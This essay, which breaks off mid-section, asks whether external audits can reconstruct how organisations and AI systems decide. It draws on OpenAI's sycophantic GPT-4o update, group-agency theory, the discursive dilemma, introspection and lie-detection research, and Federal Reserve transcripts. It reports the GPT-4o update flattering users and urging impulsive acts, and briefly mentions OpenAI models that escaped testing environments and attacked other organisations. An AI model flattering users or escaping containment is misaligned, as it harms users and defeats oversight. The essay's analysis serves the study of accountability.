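# Whether external auditing can reveal how organisations and AI systems decide

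## What an outside inspector would have to see

In an external audit, an independent party checks claims against evidence and reports a conclusion to others. In the most familiar kind, an outside accountant compares the figures a firm's managers publish with invoices, bank statements and stock. Auditors also examine factories, hospitals and, more recently, AI systems. They mostly check whether a figure is right or a safeguard works. It is harder to reconstruct a decision process, meaning the steps by which a person, organisation or AI system gets from information to a choice. Customers, regulators and courts often want to know how decisions they had no part in were made, and they usually start with little more than the decider's own account.

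### A release and the reasons for it

OpenAI's decision to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025 has an unusually full public record. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them into impulsive acts, behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout.

OpenAI published its own explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. Before the launch, automated tests had mostly given good results, as had an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while the company measured their reactions. But some of the expert testers who try each model before launch had indicated that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' impressions against the test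 results, launched the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

An inspector of this launch might first want to know the decision rule, which is the mapping from inputs to choices that a decider actually follows, whatever rule it claims to follow. The inputs here were test scores, user reactions and testers' opinions, and the choice was whether to launch or hold. A single launch is consistent with many rules. Perhaps OpenAI never let testers' doubts outweigh good numbers, or perhaps it did so only when the testers could name a specific danger. To tell which rule it followed, the inspector would need to examine other launches, especially ones where the numbers looked good and the testers were alarmed. OpenAI has since promised to block launches on qualitative signals even when A/B results are favourable, but only its conduct at later launches can show whether it keeps that promise.

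An inspector might also want the stated reason for a choice, which the decision-maker gives in speech, minutes or written reasoning. This is easy to obtain. For example, one company wrote that it launched "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

The operative reason is the consideration that produced the choice, so that without it the choice would have differed. There is less public evidence about this. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. The return rate had by then become an important measure for the product team. "Positive signals" could cover both the preference and the return rate. If the return rate was the operative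 reason, a version that people liked just as much but opened no more often would not have been released. The employees describe what the numbers showed and that the numbers prevailed, but not which number the people in charge would have acted on alone.

The definition runs into a problem that philosophers call overdetermination. If either consideration alone would have been enough, the launch still happens when one is removed. By the counterfactual test, neither was operative, which is absurd. The sensible repair is to count the two together as the operative reason. An inspector must then think about removing considerations in combination, and ten candidates give 1,023 combinations.

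In its post about the rollback, OpenAI wrote that users were back on an earlier version with "more balanced responses". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was one of those that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly called too sycophantic, and the company kept it because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. Someone who read only the company's post would not have learned of that trade-off.

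The company wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both statements could be true if the discussion stayed outside the formal testing. An inspector with access to the channel could read the messages, check their dates and see who took part.

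Nobody carried out an external audit in this case. OpenAI reported on itself. The reporters were independent, but they had no right to demand the messages or test results, and some of their sources spoke with the company's approval while others spoke anonymously. Auditors use "assurance" to mean how much confidence in a conclusion is justified by the evidence they could see. Assurance that testers had misgivings is fairly high, since the company and its employees agree on it, but it is much lower for conclusions about what motivated the people who approved the launch.

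### The argument for observability

Slack channels make organisations look easier to inspect than people. The general argument rests on the claim that many people can decide together only by putting information and arguments into a form they share. Someone deciding alone can act on an impression she never puts into words, but in a company, a tester's unease about a model has no effect on the launch until she tells somebody.

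The next claim is that shared deliberation leaves traces, because colleagues who work in different rooms and on different days need messages, slides, tables of results and minutes. In 2020, OpenAI employees argued in memos and on Slack about whether Replika, a chatbot companion app, should keep using the company's technology.

On this argument, traces can also be copied and checked. A message has a date and an author, and a court can compel a company to hand it over. Recent cases support this. Katz (2026), in *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'*, reported on newly unsealed court evidence in which employees of OpenAI and Microsoft had privately warned that their products could replace journalism. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on subjects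 including sycophancy and user retention. If those records include the figures and messages from April 2025, the attorneys general may be able to answer the question that the reporters could not.

These claims imply that an organisation's thinking can be inspected in a way that a person's cannot. There is no written record of a person's thoughts, and people often misreport their reasons even when they are sincere.

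The premise that sharing leaves traces is weak, because people also share their reasons in speech, and a decisive conversation in a corridor may leave no record. Neither OpenAI's post nor the newspaper's account of the April launch includes who spoke when the choice was made, or what they said. If that exchange was oral, the Slack channel mainly preserves the views of the side that lost. Written records may favour that side systematically, because an employee who expects to be overruled has a motive to put her warning in writing, and the manager who overrules her has less of one. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes something like this pattern. Two employees had warned executives by e-mail about security months before OpenAI's models escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations. In this case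 the executives' reply did become known, and it was that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The argument gives no evidence of how often the decisive words go unrecorded, or how often someone later deletes or alters the record.

### The same argument for AI models

For AI systems the argument looks stronger still. A language model such as GPT-4o produces text by arithmetic. It has a very large store of numbers, called weights, which training has fixed; it combines them with the user's input to produce intermediate results, called activations, and from these it computes the next fragment of text. Each of these operations takes place on a machine that somebody controls, so an engineer can record all of them. She can also run the computation again. With the same weights, the same input, the same software and the same random numbers for choosing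 among likely continuations, the model gives the same output. (In practice this takes some care, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the rounding then differs slightly.)

Rerunning an AI system's decision matters more than recording it. The engineer can change one detail of the input, keep everything else the same, and see whether the choice changes. This directly tests the "without it" condition in the definition of an operative reason. An auditor can't do this with a company, because nobody can hold the April 2025 launch meeting again with the return figures left out.

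How much of this an outsider can do depends on access. Black-box access means being able only to submit inputs to a system and see its outputs, which is roughly what every ChatGPT user has. An inspector with this access can still vary the input and see how the output changes, which may tell her a good deal about the decision rule. White-box access means being able to examine a system's internal workings, such as a model's weights and activations. Only someone with white-box access can record every computation, and a company that keeps its weights secret decides who gets that access.

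Even if an inspector has complete access, the argument rests on a further, weak premise, that a person who has the recording can understand it. A model with 100 billion weights performs about 200 billion arithmetic operations for each fragment of text it handles, so an answer of a thousand fragments takes about 200 trillion. Reading one operation per second would take over six million years, and the reader would find only multiplications and additions, not a reason for the answer.

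OpenAI had every weight of the model, but its explanation of the sycophantic update described how the model was trained. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it may well be right. It explains how the model acquired a tendency to flatter, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at any particular flattering answer.

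### Organisations as agents

All this assumes that an organisation has reasons of its own. But perhaps only people have reasons. In that case, "OpenAI decided" would be shorthand for what certain executives decided, and an inspector should simply find out what each of them thought.

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued against the view that talk of a corporation's decisions is just shorthand for the decisions of its members. He held that every corporation has a "corporate internal decision structure", made up of a chart of positions and levels of authority and a set of rules for recognising a decision as the corporation's own and not merely an employee's. In his example, three Gulf Oil executives vote on whether to join a uranium cartel. They work from a large number of papers by junior staff, whose private motives for writing as they did have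 largely been filtered out by the time the papers reach the executives. Because the company's rules authorise the three to decide by vote, their vote counts as Gulf Oil's decision.

An inspector needs to know an organisation's decision structure before she can tell what a document is evidence of. In OpenAI's review process as it stood in April 2025, certain safety evaluations could block a launch, while testers' impressions of a model's personality were something to weigh. The same complaint would therefore have had a different standing depending on which of the two it appeared in. In French's terms, the company's promise to treat behaviour problems as launch-blocking is a change to the structure. Organisation charts can mislead, because a firm may in practice defer to somebody three levels down, and the inspector then has to find the structure that people actually use.

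In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit treat bodies such as governments, political parties, trade unions, churches and universities as agents. According to Pauer-Studer (2014), the book relies on a functionalist account of agency, in which something is an agent if it has a method of turning representations of the world, together with motivations, into actions. A group agent is therefore an organisation, distinct from its members, that forms judgements and acts on them through its own procedures.

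In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues for the existence of group agents by appealing to explanation. Economists model firms as rational actors with beliefs and goals, and many scholars of international relations model states the same way. If nobody can make sense of how these bodies behave without treating them as agents, that is a provisional reason to think they are agents. The pedestrians who happen to be on a street fail this test, because treating them as one agent explains nothing further. List allows for deep conflicts and power struggles among the members of a group agent.

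The view matters in practice when a search for the responsible individual fails. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. List, who takes the example from Pettit, recounts that an inquiry found the company's safety procedures terrible, yet nobody bore legal responsibility to an extent that seemed adequate. An inspector looking for the person whose reasoning led to the disaster might have found many small lapses but no such person.

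List also compares group agents with AI systems, and suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social instead of electronic. Both combine information from several sources and revise their beliefs, and both have an internal architecture that somebody could study. But he notes that a group agent is made up of people, and its attitudes depend on theirs in a complicated way, whereas people only design and operate an AI system. Interviewing a committee's members therefore gives an inspector evidence about the committee's judgement, but interviewing a model's designers gives evidence about what they were trying to build.

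### The discursive dilemma

A small voting problem shows how complicated the dependence can be in a group. Legal scholars found it in courts with several judges, and Pettit generalised it and named it the discursive dilemma. In a contract case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain action (P) and the defendant did it (Q).

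| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority votes are inconsistent because the court accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". If the judges vote on the two premises and deduce the verdict from the results, the defendant is liable. If they vote directly on the verdict, they find the defendant not liable by two to one.

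The court could also vote on the questions in sequence and treat each answer as binding on later ones. Its official findings would then depend on the order of the votes, even if its members' opinions stayed the same. If it votes on P and then Q, it accepts both and must find the defendant liable. If it votes on P and then the verdict, it accepts P and rejects liability, so it must deny Q, although two of its three members believe Q. If it votes on Q and then the verdict, it must deny P.

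Someone who knew exactly what each judge thought about P, Q and the verdict would still not know what the court had decided unless she also knew the court's procedure. Judges usually know their own procedure, so a complete reading of their minds would reveal it, but a reading of only their opinions on the case would not.

*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) gives an example in which a company's decision goes against the view of every employee. The employees, who own the company, must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree to do so provided the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of the three employees accepts two of these conditions and rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet each condition has a majority of two to one, and if a chairperson takes a show of hands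 on each condition and draws the conclusion from the results, the company makes the sacrifice. An inspector who interviewed the employees afterwards would find that they had all opposed it.

A cleverer voting rule cannot remove the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a theorem that Franz Dietrich and List proved in 2007. It concerns procedures that accept any combination of consistent individual opinions, always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements, settle each question only by what members think about that question, and respect unanimity. For sets of connected questions like the court's, the only procedures that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, which always copy the judgements of one fixed member. A group that wants neither a dictator nor contradictions has to relax at least one of these conditions. Voting on the premises, for instance,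 gives up the condition that members' views on a question alone settle it. Pettit describes this as a choice between responsiveness to the members' views and the rationality of the group as a whole. The inspector has to find out separately which choice a particular group has made in its procedure.

To understand a group's decision, an inspector may also have to read its earlier ones. Pettit concedes that many groups never agree on reasons. Their members vote the same way for their own reasons and share little beyond the result. This is a problem for the argument for observability, because people can sometimes decide together without putting their arguments into any common form, leaving only the vote tally as a trace. Pettit replies that such groups still accumulate past judgements, which sooner or later imply an answer to a new question. The group must then either follow its own precedents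 against the present majority or contradict itself.

Members can also exploit a procedure. Judge 2 believes P but thinks the defendant is not liable. If she knows the court will vote on the premises, she can get the verdict she wants by voting against P, which then fails by two to one. The court's record will be complete and consistent, but two of the three judges will privately reject its finding on P.

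## How far individual minds can be inspected

An inspector is unlikely to learn that Judge 2 voted against her own opinion unless she reveals it, and she has strong reasons not to. Judge 2 at least knows why she voted as she did, but experiments going back to the 1970s suggest that people often do not know what produced their choices and sincerely give a reason anyway. Better lie detection would not expose these mistaken explanations, because people who believe them are not lying.

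### Explanations that miss the cause

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a supposed consumer survey in which they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. From left to right, the pairs attracted 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices, according to figures in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. People found it more natural to explain such a choice by knit, sheerness or weave, but no real difference in these can have decided it, since the pairs were identical.

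The position effect varies between studies. Nakajima and colleagues list studies in which people preferred the middle of a row, and one in which the bias to the right appeared only under time pressure. In an earlier experiment by Nakajima's group, participants wore a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, which led them to pick goods off the shelves with the other. Those using the right hand took 62 per cent of their items from the rightmost row, and those using the left hand took 63 per cent from the leftmost. The effect may therefore be due to something more mundane than position, such as which hand is free or which pair the shopper looks at last, and neither would normally count as a reason for preferring a pair of stockings.

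Nisbett and Wilson think people didn't mention this influence because it seemed an odd reason for a choice. On their account, a person explains a choice by judging what would be a sensible cause of it, not by remembering how she made it. If so, people should overlook real influences that seem silly and credit sensible-sounding ones that had no effect. In another of their experiments, some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent of these students said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

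Nisbett and Bellows tested the idea by comparing people who had made a judgement with outsiders who had not. The participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, including whether she was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her intelligence, sympathy and flexibility and how much they liked her, then said how much each detail had affected each rating. Their reports matched the real effects almost perfectly for intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94, but the correlation was −0.31 for liking and close to zero for sympathy and flexibility. The outsiders had read no file and answered only general questions, such as how a person's good looks would affect their liking for her. Their answers were about as accurate as the participants' for all four ratings,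 with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence and similarly poor results for the others.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude from this that a person's report is evidence that she has access to her own reasoning only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. An inspector can apply the same test. If a manager says she hired a candidate for his qualifications, and anyone who had read the job advertisement would have guessed the same, her testimony adds little even if it is true.

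The evidence has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people's reports to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than those reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The stocking study also shows only a pattern across the group. About 13 of the 52 people would have picked the rightmost pair if position had made no difference, and 21 did, so position probably determined about eight of those choices, but the results don't show which ones.

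Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people notice when a choice they have made is switched. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Each participant had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. After excluding two people who had seen through a botched trick, the researchers counted 354 switches. Participants noticed 46 of these (13 per cent) at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even when the count included every switch they later claimed to have spotted. The researchers then described such an experiment to those who had missed every switch, and 84 per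 cent of them said they would have noticed.

After most of the switches, people explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the face in their hand had. For example, a participant who had picked a blonde might say she had liked the dark hair. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found the false ones as emotional, detailed and certain as the ordinary ones. An interviewer who judged explanations by their fluency and confidence would be no better at telling them apart.

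This doesn't show that ordinary explanations are false. Few people have much at stake in ranking strangers' faces, and Johansson and colleagues are sure that most participants would have caught the trick if they had been looking for it. Some explanations even fitted the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the face participants had been handed was solemn.

Split-brain patients are a more extreme case. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains to control severe epilepsy. In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken's claw on the right, where only the left half of his brain could see it, and a snowy scene on the left, where only the right half could. When they asked him to point to related pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. Because Gazzaniga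 and LeDoux had arranged what each half saw, they had good grounds for thinking that the snow had prompted him to choose the shovel. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, had no information about the snow. Yet he explained without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Such patients are very rare and an intact brain shares information between its halves, so we can't infer from this case how often healthy people give mistaken reasons for their choices.

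### Catching lies

None of these people was trying to deceive anyone, so even a perfect lie detector would have passed them all, and real lie detection is far from perfect.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled studies in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying, with no special training or equipment. They were right 54 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. They recognised 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies, since people tend to believe what they hear. Those who could see the speaker but not hear her did barely better than chance, and worse than people who read a transcript. Bond and DePaulo suspect that the popular picture of a liar as someone who fidgets and avoids eye contact misleads judges, because an honest person afraid of being disbelieved may look the same. Practice does not seem to help much either. *Lie defectives*,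 in Science News, describes a later analysis by the same two researchers in which experienced judges were no better than inexperienced ones.

These experiments tested how well people read a stranger's words and manner in a brief encounter. An auditor can also check a stranger's statements against records such as invoices or calendars, which is a better use of time than watching body language.

The polygraph replaces the observer's impression with measurements of heart rate and other bodily responses. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, found that tests about a specific incident could separate lies from truth well above chance but well below perfection, at least among people untrained in beating them. The median result in its laboratory data was 0.86 on an accuracy index that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect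 test. The index can be read as the probability that a randomly chosen liar produces a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen truth-teller. Accuracy outside the laboratory is almost certainly lower.

Even a better test would do badly at screening a workforce. The National Research Council imagines giving a test with an accuracy index of 0.90 to 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. Someone has to decide how suspicious a chart must look before an employee fails.

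| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that a person who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

The sensitive setting catches 80 per cent of the spies and wrongly fails 16 per cent of the loyal employees. But the 80 per cent comes out of 10 people and the 16 per cent out of nearly 10,000. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

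P(spy | fails) = (0.80 × 0.001) / (0.80 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999) ≈ 0.005,

or about one in 200. The strict setting classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, which is still worse than the 99.9 per cent that the agency would achieve by testing nobody and trusting everybody.

The same test is far more useful where there is already good reason for suspicion. The National Research Council compares the employees with 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. At the sensitive setting, 4,000 guilty suspects and about 800 innocent ones fail, so a suspect who fails has an 83 per cent chance of being guilty. For an auditor, this favours questioning particular people about a particular decision over screening a whole company for dishonesty. The US Department of Energy made a similar change in 2006, when it ended polygraph screening without specific cause, according to the Congressional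 Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

Brain scanning has not produced a dependable replacement for the polygraph. As of 2003, no alternative, including measures of brain activity, had outperformed it. Researchers have since reported high accuracy in some laboratory studies using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow in the brain. But in 2011 Giorgio Ganis and colleagues showed that the accuracy of their own method fell from 100 to 33 per cent once participants learned to make tiny, hidden movements of their fingers and toes. In 2012 a US federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a defendant's brain-scan evidence.

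There is also some doubt about what the scans detect. Sangil Lee and colleagues reported in 2024 that a program trained to recognise lying could also predict choices in a task that involved no deception, which suggested that much of its predictive power came from other processes. They removed much of this contamination, so the method may improve. The screening arithmetic would still apply to any scanner about as accurate as the polygraph.

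### What people can report

Many psychologists think the sceptics have gone too far. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that Nisbett and Wilson's participants answered badly because the experimenters asked for information the participants had never had in mind. On their model, people can report what they are paying attention to while it is still in short-term memory. A participant cannot remember why she behaved differently from people in another group, because she never made that comparison. If the question comes late, or if general knowledge is enough to answer it, she will probably infer an answer instead of recalling one.

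Ericsson and Simon therefore prefer to have people think aloud while they work, and to check their words against other records of what they did. In one set of card-sorting experiments that they cite, people stated their rule on each trial and then put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Sorting cards by an explicit rule is about as easy to report as a decision can be. Ericsson and Simon accept that steps which people have repeated until they are automatic tend to drop out of the report. This is awkward for auditors, because an experienced underwriter or surgeon has made the same kind of decision thousands of times. (An AI model's written reasoning, which resembles thinking aloud, can also omit what drove the answer.)

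In a 2014 critical review of research on unconscious influences, Ben Newell and David Shanks directly challenged the stockings experiment. Suppose a shopper examines the pairs from left to right and switches her preference to each new pair that seems no worse than the best so far. If the stockings are identical, she will tend to choose the last pair. She chose it because of how it compared with the others, just as she says, and position mattered only because it set the order in which she looked. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) offers a related defence of introspection, arguing that sceptics have wrongly expected it to reveal the causes of a decision process when its proper object is the process itself.

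This may well work as a defence of introspection, but it doesn't help an inspector much, because she will want to know about anything that affected the choice, including the viewing order. Suppose a loan officer favours whichever file she reads last, and truthfully reports that the last file looked the strongest. A rejected applicant whose file came first would still like to know about the order, but he won't learn about it from her report.

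Recent work by the psychologist Adam Morris and colleagues is more encouraging. They studied choices between options that differ in several respects, as flats differ in rent, size and distance from work. They used each person's choices to estimate how much weight she gave to each feature, compared this with the weights she reported, and found that people's reports were fairly accurate. The conditions were favourable, since the features were in plain view and each was a plausible reason for choosing. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to do well in such cases, and would attribute the accuracy to shared ideas about what matters in a flat. But shared ideas cannot explain it if two people weigh rent very differently and each reports her own weight correctly.

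### Interviews as evidence

An audit that relies on interviews or testimony has these same limits. The interviewer can reduce them by asking soon after the decision, asking about one decision instead of a general policy, and first finding out what the person was looking at, then asking why they chose as they did. The interviewer should give little weight to how confident the person seems.

When one person decides alone, that person's own account may be the only evidence. A decision made in an organisation usually leaves several witnesses and some documents, which makes lying about it riskier. If an executive misreports what he told a meeting, other people who were there can contradict him, and his account can be checked against the slides he showed them. Reporters could check OpenAI's account of its April 2025 launch against what its employees remembered.

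Extra witnesses help most with questions like who knew what, and when. They help less with motives, because they may all make the same mistake. In the experiment with the job applicant, participants and outsiders gave very similar explanations, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99, and both groups were wrong about three of the four judgements. If ten managers all say that their firm chose a supplier for its quality, they may be remembering the decision or giving the explanation that any manager would find sensible. To tell which, an inspector could look for the scores they gave each supplier before they chose, or for an earlier contract where the best product was not the cheapest.

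## Records of deliberation, and how being recorded changes it

Scores that managers wrote down before choosing a supplier are better evidence than their later recollections, because the managers could not yet have adjusted the scores to fit the choice. But an inspector can use the scores only if someone wrote them down, someone kept them, and the inspector can get hold of them. Any of these steps can fail by accident, and people who expect an outsider to read their words may make one fail on purpose.

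### From the meeting to the archive

Different kinds of records are evidence of different things. Minutes are a summary that someone writes after the meeting and the participants usually correct and approve, so they tend to contain what everyone could accept. A message shows what one person told another, and when, but not whether the recipient gave it any weight. Successive drafts show what changed, so if a warning is in the third draft of a board paper but not the fourth, an inspector can ask who removed it and why. A vote is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show why people voted as they did.

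Organisations then decide what to keep. Many companies delete e-mails and chats on a fixed schedule, which is generally lawful. In the United States, a company must stop deleting relevant messages once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Some regulated firms have stricter duties. Brokers, for instance, must keep business communications for at least three years, even when they expect no lawsuit.

Access to these records depends on who is asking. Parties to a US lawsuit can demand relevant documents from each other, and regulators can issue subpoenas. Members of the public can use freedom-of-information laws, though these mostly cover government bodies. An auditor invited by a company sees only what the company agrees to show, and outside evaluators at OpenAI have had no access to its internal messaging.

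How much of a decision an inspector can reconstruct depends on which records she gets. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, publishes its members' votes, minutes three weeks after each meeting, and a nearly complete transcript five years later. These records allow an unusual comparison between what members said and how they voted. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, made this comparison for 1989 to 1997. Voting members dissented in 7.5 per cent of their official votes, but in the discussion beforehand they disagreed with chairman Alan Greenspan's interest-rate proposal 11.8 per cent of the time, and non-voting members did so 19.3 per cent of the time. (These are Meade's corrected figures; her original article put both rates of spoken disagreement far higher.) Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*,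 found a wider gap for 1970 to 2008, when 22 per cent of members' spoken recommendations differed from the final decision but only 7 per cent of formal votes were dissents.

Someone who saw only the votes would think the committee more united than it was. Meade suggests several reasons why a member might argue against a proposal and then vote for it. The disagreement may be small, or the member may think that frequent dissents would weaken the Federal Reserve, or that the chairman deserves support because he has to defend the decision in Congress. The member may also be arguing with the next meeting in mind. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2026) find in *How Monetary Policy Is Made* that dissenters have much less influence on policy at later meetings, which is another reason not to dissent. In all these cases, the reason for the vote has little to do with which interest rate is right,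 and an inspector might notice this only by reading the transcript.

### The Federal Reserve's unknown transcripts

The transcripts exist because of a misunderstanding. Staff had taped the FOMC's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members knew about the tapes but believed that the staff erased them afterwards. The staff did record over the tapes, but only after typing out a nearly verbatim text, and they kept a copy in the archives.

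In 1993 Congressman Henry González, angry about the Fed's secrecy and about leaks to the markets, pressed the Fed to become more open. Most committee members learned that the transcripts existed during a conference call on 15 October, as they prepared for a congressional hearing. Greenspan was at first evasive with Congress. He argued that the committee could not work properly if members had to worry that their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" would be published. But the pressure grew, and the Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts with a five-year delay. In February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings, as most members had expected.

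This gave researchers a natural experiment, in which events outside their control divided the data almost as an experimenter would. Private discussions normally leave no full record, so nobody can compare them with public ones. Here the same people had talked for years believing that no full record of their words would survive, and then, from November 1993, were nearly certain that anyone could read them five years later. The change surprised nearly all of them, and they had not chosen it to improve their discussions. Still, the evidence comes from only one committee under one dominant chairman, and the economy was changing too.

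### What changed after 1993

Ellen Meade and David Stasavage were the first to use the episode, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). They recorded whether each participant agreed with Greenspan's proposal at meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan spoke first in the discussion of interest rates, so everyone after him had a definite proposal to accept or challenge. After 1993 participants were less likely to challenge it, even when Meade and Stasavage controlled for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts. As a check, they looked at the formal votes. These had always been public, so the release of transcripts should not have affected them, and Meade and Stasavage found no effect in their statistical model.

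The raw counts show a less clear pattern. *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) uses Meade's data to compare the four years before 1993 with the four years after, counting only voting members.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions counted | 325 | 320 |
| Disagreed with the chairman aloud | 48 (14.8%) | 27 (8.4%) |
| Disagreed aloud, then voted for his rate | 27 | 16 |
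| Dissented in the formal vote | 35 (10.8%) | 13 (4.1%) |

Spoken disagreement fell by 44 per cent, but formal dissent fell by 63 per cent. The votes were public throughout, so publishing them cannot explain the larger fall. Perhaps the decisions had become easier, or Greenspan more dominant. Either change would have reduced spoken disagreement somewhat even if no transcripts had been published. Meade and Stasavage's conclusion therefore depends on how well their model separates such causes from the effect of publishing the transcripts. Swank and colleagues doubt that the decisions had become easier. They counted the meetings at which the committee departed from the leaning it had adopted at the previous meeting, and found five in the earlier period and eight in the later one.

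Meade and Stasavage also expected publication to discourage members from arguing one way and voting the other, and they report that it did. Such reversals became rarer, but only about as much as spoken disagreement did. Of the members who disagreed aloud, 56 per cent then voted for Greenspan's rate in the earlier period and 59 per cent in the later one.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, studied how members spoke as well as whether they agreed. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together and estimates how much of each speech belongs to each group. After 1993 the average member used 30 per cent more words in the policy discussion but made 16 per cent fewer separate statements. Members asked 29 per cent fewer questions and cited 45 per cent more numbers. They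 seem to have started reading out prepared texts. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote in his memoir that his colleagues did this and that he quickly fell into the habit himself.

These averages could mislead, partly because after 1993 the staff lightly edited the transcripts and may have removed brief interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer members with veterans. Newer members have more of a reputation to make, so they should react more strongly to the prospect of an audience. The comparison cancels out anything that affected all members equally, such as the economy or the editing. Each result is the difference between two members whose experience at the Fed differs by 20 years, expressed as a percentage of the average before 1993.

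Some of the effects were good. Members prepare in advance for the first part of the meeting, in which they describe the economy. In this part, newcomers' use of numbers rose by 48 per cent relative to veterans', and they covered a wider range of topics. Hansen and colleagues call this discipline, because it suggests that newcomers were preparing more. In the policy discussion that follows, where members have to respond to the chairman, newcomers became more cautious. Relative to veterans, they made 34 per cent fewer statements and asked 52 per cent fewer questions. They also covered fewer topics, and their choice of topics suggested less disagreement with Greenspan, who had warned that members would conform in this way. The researchers found almost no such differences when they repeated the exercise for October 1990, when nothing had changed.

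The evidence on disagreement is weaker than the evidence on questions and statements. Hansen and colleagues estimated disagreement from the topics that members discussed. When they instead used Meade and Stasavage's direct record of who had dissented aloud, the difference between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant.

To weigh discipline against conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured how well the topics one member raised predicted what others talked about later. By this measure, newcomers became more influential after 1993 with both Greenspan and the rest of the committee, and the researchers conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. But people can take up a topic without learning anything from it, and the researchers accept that their result does not show that interest-rate decisions improved.

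Iaryczower and colleagues tried to answer that question with 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings. They too found that disagreement fell after 1993, and it fell more among governors than among the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks. Yet they estimate that publicity made recommendations more accurate overall, because gains in recessions outweighed losses in booms. On their account, members who wanted to appear competent and unbiased suppressed their habitual leanings towards high or low rates. The estimate relies heavily on a model, because nobody can observe directly which recommendation was right. If it is correct, publicity improved the advice but made the transcripts a poorer guide to members' private preferences.

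### Why an adviser may suppress good evidence

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, explains how watching an expert more closely can make her advice worse. He attributes the harm to seeing what she does rather than seeing how it turns out.

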